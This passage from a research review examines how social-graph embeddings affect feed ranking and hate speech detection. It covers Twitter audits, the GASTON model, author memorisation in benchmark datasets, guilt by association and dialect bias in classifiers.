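To examine that possibility, Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the tweets they had collected, ranking them by whether participants said they wanted to see such posts. It contained less anger than the engagement timeline and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side. Users' preferences therefore don't explain all of Twitter's amplification, but readers did want some of the hostility. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without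 hostility, the timeline became much less hostile and did not favour the reader's own side more heavily.

*Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) found a different result for abuse in Twitter's own data. Algorithmic timelines had a slightly lower rate of content that came close to breaking Twitter's rules on abuse, but their users viewed more tweets overall and so still saw more of this content in total. For example, if the rate fell by 5% and people viewed 20% more tweets, their total exposure would rise by 14%.

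This result is compatible with the findings of Milli and colleagues, because an angry political tweet may not come close to breaking any rule. Twitter also filtered its recommendations using a model that scored English tweets for marginal abuse, which *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022) describes. Twitter did not insert tweets above a set score into the timelines of people who did not follow the author. Such a filter could lower the rate of abuse even if the ranking formula favoured provocative tweets, but the model also over-penalised content about some marginalised groups.

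Other audits examine news sources rather than abuse. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), researchers showed people their algorithmic timeline for one week and their chronological timeline for another. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) summarises an experiment in which the algorithmic timeline contained less news, but the news came from less extreme and slightly more trustworthy sources. This is evidence against the idea that ranking makes everything in a feed more extreme.

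Platforms can use embeddings to filter as well as recommend. If a platform can identify a cluster of accounts that regularly harass people, it can stop suggesting them to newcomers or rank their posts lower in feeds. TwHIN's mixed results on offensive tweets suggest that such a filter would work better in some settings than others. It could also penalise harmless people with ties to the cluster, such as Fay.

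### Separating choice, objective and embedding

A platform could separate the causes by randomly assigning users to four versions of its feed. Two would use embeddings trained on the real ties, and two on ties shuffled so that each user keeps the same number of ties. Within each pair, one version would rank posts by predicted engagement and the other by what users say they want to see. All four would choose from the same posts and apply the same filters.

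If people saw more abuse with the real ties than with the shuffled ones under the same ranking objective, the difference would come from what the embeddings had learned about who is connected to whom. If exposure to abuse changed with the objective while the embeddings stayed the same, the choice of objective would be the cause. The effects could also combine, for instance if real ties increased exposure to abuse only when the system ranked by engagement.

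To measure choice, the platform could add a few random posts and account suggestions to every feed and record which ones people opened, followed or said they wanted. People who chose hostile accounts even from random suggestions would be showing a preference that the recommender had not created during the experiment. Independent raters would need to judge the content without knowing which feed it came from, and report both the rate of abuse and the total each person saw. The test should run for months, because new ties affect later recommendations.

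Researchers without access to a platform could start with a smaller test of GASTON. They could take past members of two subreddits that Reddit later banned for hate speech, and count how many other banned subreddits appear in the model's top ten recommendations for them. They could then compare these results with those for members of harmless subreddits of similar size, and retrain the model with shuffled memberships to see how much the membership ties contributed. This would measure what the model recommends, but not how many people would accept the recommendations.

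## Detecting hate speech with social ties

Brannon and colleagues thought that models might be meant to learn toxic patterns for some uses, including hate speech detection. The same sentence can be abuse, a joke or a reclaimed slur, and knowing who wrote it and where can help a moderator decide which it is. Researchers have reported large gains from giving detectors this information. But some of those gains may come from the detector recognising a few prolific authors, so they need checking against how the researchers collected and split their data.

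### Four kinds of context

In a review of abuse detection, Mishra and colleagues give the example "Had an accident, women can't drive it seems!" This is probably a self-deprecating joke if a woman posts it about her own crash, but more likely an insult to women if a man posts it about a stranger. A detector that processes only the text must give both posts the same score.

Reclaimed slurs cause similar trouble. *HateCheck* (2020) introduced a set of test sentences that contrast hateful statements with harmless ones easily mistaken for hate, and applied it to two commercial detectors and to language models close to the best of the time. The detectors were too sensitive to particular words and did poorly on reclaimed slurs, negated hatred and posts that argue against hate speech.

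Mishra and colleagues describe four kinds of context that could help. One is a community's norms, which affect what its members find offensive. For instance, whether a racial slur is hostile may depend on the ethnicity of both the writer and the person addressed.

People invent slang and turn ordinary words into slurs, and a detector can learn the new meanings from how others in the user's social circle use the words. People in a circle also share stereotypes, so the topics they usually discuss can reveal the prejudice behind a veiled remark.

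The fourth is the demographic setting. One study cited in the review mapped hateful tweets across the United States and found more slurs against racial and sexual minorities in less diverse areas.

Demographic information is also the riskiest of the four. Mishra and colleagues warn that a detector given a trait such as gender may treat everyone of that gender alike, and they consider patterns learned from a social graph safer. But the Pokec experiments showed that averaging over neighbours can reveal a user's region even when nobody supplies it, so using a graph does not remove the risk.

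### Author embeddings on Twitter

Early experiments mostly used a dataset that Waseem and Hovy released in 2016, with 16,907 tweets labelled as racist, sexist or neither. Adding the gender of each tweet's author to a text classifier hardly helped, raising F1 from 73.89 to 73.93. Mishra and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding node2vec embeddings computed from the follow graph.

*Abusive Language Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks* then added every tweet to the graph as a node tied to its author. The graph convolutional network took as input the words in each tweet and the combined words of each author's tweets. It learned to predict the labels over two rounds of message passing. Each author's embedding from the first round replaced the node2vec embedding. This embedding reflects what the author and their neighbours write, with more weight on words that helped predict abuse.

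| Study | Input to the classifier | Racism F1 | Sexism F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Text | 72.28 | 72.09 |
| First | Node2vec embedding of the author | 0.61 | 70.88 |
| First | Text and node2vec embedding | 75.09 | 82.47 |
| Second | Text | 75.28 | 71.38 |
| Second | Text and node2vec embedding | 78.15 | 82.61 |
| Second | Text and graph network embedding | 79.49 | 84.44 |

The first study's best score for sexism, 82.75, came from a version with a neural text model, which scored 72.24 without the author embeddings.

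Comparing the two studies directly exaggerates the benefit of adding tweets to the graph. F1 on racism was 75.09 in the first study and 79.49 in the second, but the second used different random splits, and its text-only classifier was already three points better. On the same splits, the graph network embedding added 1.3 points for racism and 1.8 for sexism. Node2vec scored almost the same on the larger graph, so the tweet nodes alone made little difference, and the improvement came from training on the words and labels.

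The gain for sexism is much larger, at more than ten points. Mishra and colleagues attribute it to close ties among many of the 527 users who posted sexist tweets. Much of it could also come from the model recognizing individual users.

### A few authors wrote most of the hate

Nine users wrote all 1,972 racist tweets in the original dataset. Later researchers could download only the tweets still online, and they counted between five and eight authors of racist tweets. One account wrote most of the racist tweets in every version. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (Klubička and Fernández, 2018) found that this account wrote 1,927 of the 1,942 still available. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) reported that two other accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets.

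In their review, Mishra and colleagues call this comment distribution bias. A small number of users wrote most of the comments, so a model can do well by learning those users' habits. In the first node2vec study, the author embedding alone caught 75% of the sexist tweets, but a classifier that only recognised the two prolific accounts would have caught about as many. The users who posted sexist tweets were also well connected, so the embedding may have relied on their social ties instead. The score does not distinguish between these two explanations.

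The racism results are odder. With only the author embedding, F1 was 0.61 out of 100, although one account had written nearly all the racist tweets. Perhaps that account was among the roughly 400 with no ties in the graph, which all shared an embedding of zeros. If so, the classifier could not tell it from hundreds of others. The embedding might still have helped when combined with the text, because a lack of ties could be a clue to racism. That clue would be a quirk of the dataset and would not show that racists form communities.

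The labels also depended partly on who was posting. Klubička and Fernández list the annotation rules, one of which counted an ambiguous tweet as offensive if it was on a relevant topic and contained an offensive screen name. The most prolific racist account had an anti-Islam name, so a model could match the annotators' labels for its tweets by recognising the account alone. About 30% of the tweets labelled hateful contained "RT", which marks a repeat of someone else's tweet, and some of these came from people objecting to what they quoted.

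Text-only scores on this dataset are unreliable too. Wiegand and colleagues trained a text classifier on the dataset and tested it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, though at most 5% were. The dataset contains many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, so the classifier had learned to associate the subject with abuse. When the researchers removed 25 topic words like these from the dataset, the classifier's F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7.

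### Splitting the data by user

Suppose one user wrote 100 hateful tweets, and researchers put a random tenth of all tweets in the test set. About 90 of that user's tweets go into the training set, so a model that has learned only to recognise the user will flag the rest correctly. If the researchers split the data by user instead, all 100 tweets go into either the training set or the test set, and recognising the user doesn't help. Both experiments in the table above split the data by tweet.

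Splitting the data by user does not correct label distribution bias, which arises when a dataset includes only a user's abusive comments. Suppose 50 users each posted 20 comments, only one of which was abusive, and the researchers kept only the abusive ones. A model that flagged every comment from these users would make no mistakes on their comments in the dataset, but on the platform 19 of every 20 flags would be wrong. If the 50 users know each other, a graph model could also wrongly flag their friends' comments.

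*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) retested two systems that had reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on the Waseem and Hovy data. One team had trained its word embeddings on the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets. The other had duplicated tweets from the rarer classes before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could appear in both the training and test sets. With these mistakes corrected, both systems scored below 80%. They scored below 50% on other datasets of tweets, and below 44% on the original dataset when the training set contained no tweets by the test users.

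Neither system received information about authors or their ties. They had apparently learned the prolific accounts' writing style and favourite topics from the text alone, so removing the social graph does not prevent a model from memorising authors. But the lowest score may understate how well these systems could do with better data, because the training set contains hardly any examples of racism when the account that wrote almost all the racist tweets is in the test set. When Arango and colleagues added tweets from a second dataset and limited the number per user, the systems generalised better.

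Wiegand and colleagues did not retest the systems that used author embeddings. They note that two such systems, including the node2vec one, had been evaluated only on this dataset, and they expect author information to be less useful in reality, where abuse comes from far more people. The early results therefore do not show how much social ties help with users the detector has never encountered.

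A platform might still want to recognise repeat offenders, but it could do so with a record of past violations, without a social graph or a language model. Some researchers also object to using authorship at all. When Arango and colleagues asked the organisers of a 2019 hate speech competition which tweets shared an author, the organisers declined to say, citing privacy and arguing that detection should focus on language and not on users.

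### Classifying users instead of posts

In *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter*, Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues (2018) classified whole accounts, so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets. They collected data on 100,386 users, with 2,286,592 retweet ties and up to 200 tweets per user. Crowdworkers labelled 4,972 of the accounts and judged 544 of them hateful.

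About 41% of the hateful users' retweets were of other hateful users, roughly 71 times what that group's share of the network would suggest. This contrasts with the weak clustering that Kumar and colleagues found among replies on Reddit, and fits the idea that retweets signal agreement more often than replies do. Hateful users used fewer words related to hate, anger and violence than other users did, so a detector that relied on hostile vocabulary might miss them.

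The researchers compared GraphSAGE with a set of decision trees that used the same information about each user but none about the user's neighbours. They also predicted which accounts Twitter would suspend over the next few months.

| Users to find | Model | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Decision trees | 52.0 | 88.4 |
| Hateful | GraphSAGE | 67.0 | 95.4 |
| Suspended | Decision trees | 48.4 | 88.6 |
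| Suspended | GraphSAGE | 55.8 | 93.3 |

These results are better evidence that social ties help detect hate speech than the early tweet experiments. The test on suspended accounts is especially useful because its labels came from Twitter, so the graph's advantage did not depend on the crowdworkers' judgements. But GraphSAGE and decision trees differ in more than their use of ties, so comparing GraphSAGE on real and shuffled ties would have isolated the effect better. Both models represented a user's text by averaging word embeddings, which loses most of the meaning of individual tweets.

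A model of this kind estimates whether a person is hateful, rather than whether a post is. Mishra and colleagues recommend using social information to judge comments instead, since a platform might otherwise exclude someone from a conversation because of past behaviour.

Their review also covers a study by Del Tredici and colleagues that did classify tweets. It used a graph attention network on retweet ties, and adding the resulting user embeddings to the text raised F1 by five points. The tweets came from a dataset that began with a random sample, and Wiegand and colleagues found much less topic bias in it than in the Waseem and Hovy data. The gain is therefore less likely to come from a few unusual accounts.

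### How GASTON learns from communities

On Reddit, the community where a comment appears may matter more than the author's individual ties. "I feel like I can't breathe" is probably a plea for support when posted in a subreddit about depression, and a physical symptom when posted in one where doctors answer questions. Wloch and colleagues designed GASTON to take the community into account. Its graph has nodes for users, texts and communities. Edges connect each text to its author and community, and each user to every community where they have posted or commented.

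GASTON starts with the communities. It gives each user and community an embedding and trains them on pairs of communities, one where the user has been active and one where they have not. The usual form of this loss is

loss = −log σ(u · c⁺ − u · c⁻)

Here u is the user's embedding, c⁺ is the embedding of the community they joined, and c⁻ is the embedding of the other community. If u·c⁺ is 2.0 and u·c⁻ is 0.5, the loss is 0.20. If the two values are swapped, the loss is 1.70. Communities with many members in common end up with similar embeddings, whatever their members write.

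The rest of the training combines these embeddings with text:

1. The model sets each user's embedding to the average of the embeddings of the communities where they are active.
2. A language model called EmbeddingGemma turns each post or comment into an embedding.
3. Three rounds of message passing update all the embeddings. The network learns separate weights for each type of edge, so it can treat a text's author differently from its community.
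4. In each batch, the model hides some of the text embeddings and tries to reconstruct them from the surrounding graph. It also learns to distinguish real edges from false ones.

The total loss is

L = α × L(text) + (1 − α) × L(edges)

L(text) is the average squared distance between the hidden text embeddings and the reconstructions, and L(edges) is the cross-entropy for the edges. Wloch and colleagues set α to 0.5. Unlike the frozen network embeddings in LMSOC and SocialBERT, GASTON's community embeddings change during this stage, so they can also encode information about what members write.

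GASTON's text objective is a direct example of the mechanism behind the ConGraT warning. The model must reconstruct a hidden post from information such as its author and community. If posts in a subreddit are usually hostile, the best estimate is a hostile post, so training rewards the model for associating the community with abuse.

The training data contained 6.4 million texts by 4.7 million users in 6,132 communities. Users averaged fewer than two texts each, so the model had little chance to memorise individual writing styles. Wloch and colleagues also kept only top-level posts with a score of at least 25. This filter could keep hostile posts that other users approved of, while removing those that drew disapproval.

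### GASTON's results

Wloch and colleagues then trained GASTON on labelled comments and posts for four tasks: detecting hate speech, detecting violations of a subreddit's rules, detecting stress and scoring toxicity. They compared it with BERT, BERT plus a fixed community embedding, and their own reconstruction of OMCA. OMCA uses the same three types of node as GASTON but starts each community's embedding as the average of its texts.

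The first three tasks show F1 followed by accuracy. For toxicity, the table shows the correlation between predicted and human scores.

| Model | Hate speech | Rule violations | Stress | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.841 / 0.828 | 0.696 / 0.754 | 0.911 / 0.854 | 0.663 |
| BERT with community | 0.889 / 0.854 | 0.710 / 0.761 | 0.939 / 0.894 | 0.670 |
| OMCA | 0.916 / 0.892 | 0.961 / 0.953 | 0.929 / 0.878 | 0.525 |
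| GASTON | 0.920 / 0.901 | 0.971 / 0.967 | 0.914 / 0.856 | 0.598 |
| GASTON, frozen communities | 0.896 / 0.873 | 0.972 / 0.977 | 0.888 / 0.816 | 0.422 |
| GASTON, averaged communities | 0.885 / 0.861 | 0.754 / 0.783 | 0.906 / 0.842 | 0.386 |
| GASTON, older text encoder | 0.913 / 0.895 | 0.971 / 0.978 | 0.889 / 0.817 | 0.561 |

The accuracies are safer to compare than the F1 scores. Wloch and colleagues describe F1 as an average over both classes, but in a two-class task such an average can never exceed accuracy, and many of the reported F1 scores do.

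GASTON detected hate speech with an accuracy 7.3 percentage points higher than BERT's. Just adding a community embedding to BERT closed 2.6 points of that gap. GASTON also used a newer text encoder, but a version with XLNet, an older language model, still reached an accuracy of 0.895, so most of the advantage over BERT probably didn't come from the newer encoder.

The lead over OMCA was less than one point, and it may be due to chance. Wloch and colleagues gave no error bars because repeating the training would have taken too many resources.

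The simpler text models did better on the other two tasks. BERT with a community embedding had the highest accuracy for stress, and both BERT models beat GASTON at scoring toxicity. Wloch and colleagues attribute this to the datasets, which have about 4,000 and 5,000 examples and may be too small to train a graph model. The raters may also have based their toxicity scores mainly on the wording, in which case information about the community would add little.

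The results for rule violations seem to be the strongest evidence for using context. In one example, a user gave a username and an age and asked others to add them on Snapchat. The wording was not hostile, and BERT passed the comment, but it broke the rules of a subreddit for teenagers. GASTON correctly flagged it. However, this task includes off-topic comments and formatting mistakes, so a model that does well at it does not necessarily detect abuse well.

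The tests of GASTON's components are also hard to interpret. When Wloch and colleagues replaced the membership-based community embeddings with averages of each community's texts, accuracy on rule violations fell from 0.967 to 0.783. They conclude that knowing who takes part in a community is more informative than averaging what people write there. But OMCA also starts from averaged texts and reached an accuracy of 0.953. Averaging alone therefore cannot explain the drop, which may depend on how the averaged embeddings interact with the rest of GASTON.

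### Whether the community alone predicts the label

A detector could also get a high score by learning which communities are hostile. Suppose a dataset contains 100 comments from each of ten subreddits. In five of them, 90 comments are hateful, and in the other five, ten are. A model that ignores the text and labels each comment by its subreddit will be right 90% of the time, but it will miss every hateful comment in the friendly subreddits and flag every harmless one in the hostile subreddits.

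Wloch and colleagues did not test a model given only the community's identity, so this explanation remains possible for hate speech. They argue that the community embedding mainly affects decisions on borderline comments and does not make GASTON flag everything from a hostile subreddit. Reporting accuracy for each subreddit would check this, since a model given only the community's identity could not distinguish between comments in the same subreddit. The researchers could also exclude whole subreddits from the training labels, much as splitting by user excludes whole authors.

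Community identity is a less likely explanation for the results on rule violations. BERT with a community embedding had that information, but its accuracy was only 0.761, compared with 0.967 for GASTON. GASTON could be making better use of context, but the difference is large enough to justify checking the data for leaks. The original dataset contained only comments and labels, so Wloch and colleagues looked up each comment's author and community through Reddit's API. If moderators had already removed the comments that broke the rules, the lookup might have returned less information about them, and a graph model could have learned to use the missing information to identify violations.

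### Combining text with a conversation

The experiment by Cécillon and colleagues on French game chat gives clearer evidence that social ties add useful information to text. Combining the best text and graph embeddings raised F1 from about 81 to 86.27.

The researchers tried three ways to combine the two sources. Early fusion joins the embeddings and trains one classifier on the result. Late fusion trains a classifier on each source and gives their scores to a third classifier. Hybrid fusion gives the third classifier both the embeddings and the scores.

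| Sources combined | Early | Late | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best text and graph embeddings | 85.84 | 85.29 | 86.27 |
| Best text embedding and GraphWave | 85.99 | 85.80 | 86.11 |
| Two text embeddings | 79.85 | 80.10 | 80.34 |

The choice of method made little difference. Even late fusion, which reduces everything to two numbers, achieved most of the gain. Combining two text embeddings did not improve results, so the gain came from the conversation rather than from giving the classifier more numbers.

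The graph method that scored 86.27 is also unlikely to have done so by recognising authors. It could use their identifiers, so it might have recognised repeat offenders, but GraphWave did almost as well without identifiers or text, using only the pattern of who exchanged messages with whom.

GraphWave's advantage came from how people reacted to a message, such as by replying in large numbers or ignoring it. These reactions concern a particular exchange rather than the author's friends or communities, so using them seems less likely to penalize someone for the people they know.

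### Text models without ties

Researchers measured most of these gains against text models that are weak by the standards of 2026, from counts of short letter strings to BERT. Social ties may add less to a stronger language model, which may extract more from the wording. Such a model could also take the preceding conversation as text, without a graph.

The recent language models that Debevc and colleagues tested were, on average, only slightly better than guessing at detecting hate speech aimed at women or Black people. The researchers did not give the models information about users' social ties, so the study does not show whether that information would have corrected the mistakes.

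Every type of detector could score lower in ordinary use than in published tests. *HateDay* (2024) built a dataset to represent one day on Twitter because performance in real settings was largely unknown and published scores might be substantial overestimates. In the early Twitter experiments, the best classifier for sexism had a precision of 88% and a recall of 81% on data where 19% of tweets were sexist, so it wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the non-sexist tweets. If only 1% of tweets were sexist and these error rates stayed the same, about three in four of its flags would be wrong.

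A direct test would give a current language model the same posts in four versions: alone, with the preceding conversation, with an embedding of the author's ties, and with both. The posts should come from a random sample, and no user should appear in both training and test data. If the embedding improved accuracy when the model already had the conversation, the social graph would be adding information that the text lacked.

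## Guilt by association, dialect and abuse treated as normal

Social ties helped several detectors catch more abuse, but they can also lead detectors to flag people who have written nothing hostile. Guilt by association means judging a user abusive because of their ties rather than their posts. One way to test for it is to change a harmless user's ties and keep their posts the same. On the invented message board, Chloe complained about a bus and knows Dev, who swore at Ana. If a detector flags Chloe but stops flagging her once researchers delete her tie to Dev, the tie caused the error.

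Text-only detectors can make a similar mistake by wrongly flagging people who write in a minority dialect. Detectors can also miss abuse because everyone in a community writes that way.

### How much a tie reveals

Suppose 1% of a platform's users are hateful. Of the hateful users, 70% have a hateful neighbour in the social graph, compared with 5% of everyone else. For 10,000 users, the numbers are:

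| | Hateful neighbour | No hateful neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful users | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless users | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All | 565 | 9,435 | 10,000 |

A user with a hateful neighbour is hateful with probability 70/565, or about 12%. The tie is evidence, since it raises the probability from 1% to 12%, and having no such tie lowers it to 0.3%. But if a platform suspended everyone with a hateful neighbour, it would wrongly suspend about 88 of every 100 people it suspended.

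The same calculation in odds is

odds after = odds before × P(tie | hateful) / P(tie | harmless) = 1/99 × 0.70/0.05 = 14/99

A tie to a hateful user always multiplies the odds that a user is hateful by 14, so the resulting probability depends on how common hateful users are. In the Twitter sample that Ribeiro and colleagues had labelled, 11% of users were hateful. With the same tie percentages, a user in that sample with a hateful neighbour would have a 63% chance of being hateful. A detector that relies on ties can therefore look much more reliable in a study than on a platform where hateful users are rarer.

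Text scores have the same weakness. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports low precision even among the tweets that models scored as most hateful. On average, 38% of the top-scoring 0.5% of tweets were merely offensive, meaning they used profane or aggressive wording but didn't target a protected group.

Combining ties with text can also protect harmless people from being flagged. Suppose 60 of 100 hateful users and 297 of 9,900 harmless users write a certain phrase, and that within each group, writing it is independent of having a hateful neighbour. Flagging everyone who writes the phrase would catch all 357 of them. Flagging only those who also have a hateful neighbour would catch 42 hateful users and about 15 harmless ones. The second rule makes far fewer false alarms, but they all fall on people with hateful neighbours, while others who wrote the same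 phrase would not be flagged.

Friends pick up each other's vocabulary, so the tie and the phrase are probably not independent. If a harmless user writes the phrase because their friends do, the two are partly the same evidence, and a detector that treats them as separate will be too confident.

*Abusive Language Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks* reports on a tweet about a television cooking contest that asked, "Who is gonna win the peoples choice?" A detector that combined the text with a node2vec embedding of the tweet's author labelled it sexist. The researchers attribute the error to the author's neighbours in the social graph, who had posted sexist tweets. A detector with a graph network embedding, which also reflected what users wrote, correctly left the tweet unflagged.

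A single tweet does not show how common such errors are. Adding node2vec embeddings to the text raised precision for sexism from 83.1% to 87.3%, meaning a smaller share of flagged tweets were false alarms, but lowered it for racism from 80.6% to 78.0%. The graph network embedding did slightly better than node2vec on both, but with it a tweet's classification depends partly on its author's other tweets, so a harmless tweet by someone with a history of abusive posts could still be flagged.

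### Dialect bias in text-only detectors

African-American English has its own grammar. Ghimire gives the example "She at the library studying", which omits the "is" of Standard American English. A detector that treats such features as signs of abuse penalises people for sounding like members of a group, even if it has no data on their social connections.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises the two 2019 studies that established dialect bias in abuse detection. Sap and colleagues found that features of African-American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in African-American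 English.

Part of the bias comes from the people who label the data. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Vocabulary also matters, because some words that are ordinary in African-American English are frequent in hateful posts. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because when Davidson and colleagues compared tweets that all contained the same reclaimed slur, the classifiers still rated those in African-American English as hateful more often.

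### Whether newer systems still show it

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 language models from nine organisations on 20 short messages, each written in both Standard American English and African-American English with the same content. Eighteen of the models labelled the African-American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 were more likely to label those versions as expressing anger.

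Because the messages matched in content, the gap cannot come from one set being more hostile. Ghimire's comparison is weaker on this point because it used different tweets for each dialect and assumed they were all harmless. However, Törnberg's sample of messages is small, and the newest models tested date from 2025.

The same study shows how an audit could miss dialect bias. When Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography, all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names. When Törnberg changed the dialect instead, all 19 rated the African-American English versions as less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the kind of bias that is easiest to check for.

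Training may also help the bias persist. Developers use reward models to score a language model's answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) found that reward models often give higher scores to mainstream English than to African-American English. The reward models were also 4% less accurate, on average, at matching human preferences when the text was in African-American English. The study did not test toxicity detection, so any effect on detectors is an inference.

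Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged reclaimed slurs and arguments against hate too often, and they missed hate expressed in coded language.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) examined how eight language-model systems handle reclaimed slurs. It compared their judgements of 300 posts with those of people from the communities concerned. The posts contained slurs against Black people, gay people or women. Across all three slurs, agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached 0.04. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, although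 its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

The community members often disagreed with each other, too. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), who collected the judgements for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, measured the members' agreement on a similar scale and found 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the one against Black people. The systems did best on the slur with the highest agreement and worst on the one with the lowest, so some of the systems' apparent failure may come from unstable labels.

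This disagreement also limits what a social graph could contribute. At best, a graph might indicate that an author probably belongs to the community that reclaimed a word. When Chance and colleagues told annotators to assume the author belonged to that community, agreement on whether to report a post was 0.18, compared with 0.15 when annotators were told to assume the author was an outsider. Knowing the author's community helps a little but does not settle what the author meant.

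### Ahmed and colleagues' test of social ties

In *Tackling racial bias in automated online hate detection* (2022), Ahmed, Vidgen and Hale tested whether using data on users' social ties could reduce dialect bias. Since African-American users often connect with one another, a graph network might learn the context in which a word is used without being given anyone's race. It would then be able to tell a harmless user from hateful users with similar vocabulary by their different connections.

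The researchers reused the retweet graph and labelled accounts from Ribeiro and colleagues, who had chosen the accounts by favouring users whose own tweets, or whose neighbours' tweets, contained words from lists of hateful terms. Harmless users near hateful ones are therefore probably over-represented, which makes the data a demanding test for guilt by association.

Ahmed and colleagues trained seven models on four fifths of the labelled users and tested them on the rest, rotating which fifth was held out. Three models had no information about ties between users. A fourth added hand-made measures, such as the number of users who retweeted an account. The other three were versions of GraphSAGE that combined neighbours' embeddings in different ways. All scores are percentages.

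| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no ties | 37.6 | 82.1 | 51.6 | 89.9 |
| Support vector machine, no ties | 34.8 | 77.6 | 48.0 | 87.6 |
| Neural network, no ties | 40.6 | 75.7 | 51.7 | 88.2 |
| Neural network, hand-made measures | 45.3 | 68.8 | 54.2 | 87.2 |
| GraphSAGE, strongest signal | 40.3 | 80.9 | 53.4 | 90.2 |
| GraphSAGE, learned weights | 40.6 | 82.3 | 54.3 | 90.8 |
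| GraphSAGE, average | 46.1 | 76.8 | 57.5 | 90.8 |

GraphSAGE with averaging had the best F1 and shared the best AUC, but logistic regression, the simplest model, came within one point of that AUC without using any ties between users. More than half of the users the best model flagged were not hateful. It flagged about 11% of harmless users. With the same error rates on a platform where 1% of users are hateful, about one flag in 15 would be right.

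To measure bias, the researchers ran a dialect model on users' tweets and selected the 168 users who scored above 0.8 for African-American language. They removed 32 after checking by hand, leaving 136 users, of whom eight were labeled "hateful" and 128 were not. The paper reports the five neural models' false positives and accuracy on these 136 users. The last column shows how many of the eight each model caught, calculated from those figures.

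| Model | African-American users wrongly flagged (of 128) | False positive rate, other users | Labelled hateful African-American users caught (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, no ties | 26 | 14.8% | 8 |
| Neural network, hand-made measures | 13 | 10.5% | 2 |
| GraphSAGE, strongest signal | 5 | 15.7% | 2 |
| GraphSAGE, learned weights | 1 | 15.3% | 1 |
| GraphSAGE, average | 0 | 11.1% | 0 |

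Without data on users' social ties, the neural network wrongly flagged 20.3% of harmless African-American users, compared with 14.8% of other harmless users. Adding hand-made measures of the social network made the two rates nearly equal. GraphSAGE with averaging reduced the number of false positives among African-American users from 26 to zero, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

The result is less impressive given the last column, which shows that the number of users flagged, rightly or wrongly, fell along with the false positives, from 34 of 136 to none. A rule that never flagged an African-American user would have done exactly as well on this group as the best model. Sabadin and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared languages. The language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if researchers report only false positives.

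Missing the eight users was partly the right outcome. Ahmed and colleagues read their tweets and concluded that annotators had mislabelled half of the users for using words that were harmless within their community. But one of the others had expressed hatred of LGBT people, and Twitter had suspended the account. Averaging over mostly harmless neighbours may have cleared this user too.

The group is also small. Even if the model's underlying false positive rate were 2%, it would have about an 8% chance of producing no false positives among 128 users. The dialect model selected people whose writing strongly matched African-American English, so African-American users who tweet in Standard American English were probably counted as "other" users. The experiment therefore tested bias against a dialect more directly than bias against a race.

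Ahmed and colleagues recommend caution for some of these reasons and acknowledge that rates of 0% and 11.1% are not equal, although they had chosen equal false positive rates as their standard of fairness. They think a society could still decide to favour a group that earlier detectors wrongly silenced.

### Harmless users with hateful neighbours

The best model still showed signs of guilt by association. Of the harmless users it flagged, more than half had hateful neighbours, compared with 3% of those it cleared. It wrongly flagged 492 of roughly 4,430 harmless users. Together, these figures imply that it flagged about two thirds of the harmless users who had a hateful neighbour and about 6% of those who did not.

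Ties may not account for the whole difference. The wrongly flagged users also used about 16% more words from lists of hateful terms, and their tweets were more negative in tone. The researchers read the tweets of 20 of these users and judged that five were hateful and that the annotators had mislabelled them. Others had insulted people or criticised minorities without quite expressing hate.

Ahmed and colleagues believe GraphSAGE is likely to produce far less guilt by association than other methods. They analysed the neighbours of wrongly flagged users only for their best model, so the comparison remains untested. Researchers could check by deleting each wrongly flagged user's ties to hateful accounts, running the trained model again and counting how many of these users it no longer flags.

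### When a whole community is hostile

A detector can also learn a community's habits so well that it treats abuse as normal. Suppose a comment scores 0.7 for hostility on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that judges comments by how well they fit their surroundings might flag it in a gardening community where the average is 0.1, but pass it in a community where the average is 0.7.

Wloch and colleagues describe such a case in r/TumblrInAction, a banned subreddit known for hostility to progressive politics. They give three comments that GASTON flagged as hateful but OMCA did not. Because OMCA starts from averaged posts, hostile comments would have been close to its embedding of this subreddit. GASTON starts from membership, so the subreddit's overlap with other controversial communities probably raised its estimate of hateful intent.

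The explanation is plausible, but Wloch and colleagues did not measure either step. One of their three examples is also surprisingly mild. It contains a slur for transgender people, but the writer seems to object to open hatred of them. If the people who labelled the data knew where the comment appeared, the subreddit's reputation may have influenced them. In that case, GASTON would match their label because the subreddit influenced it too.

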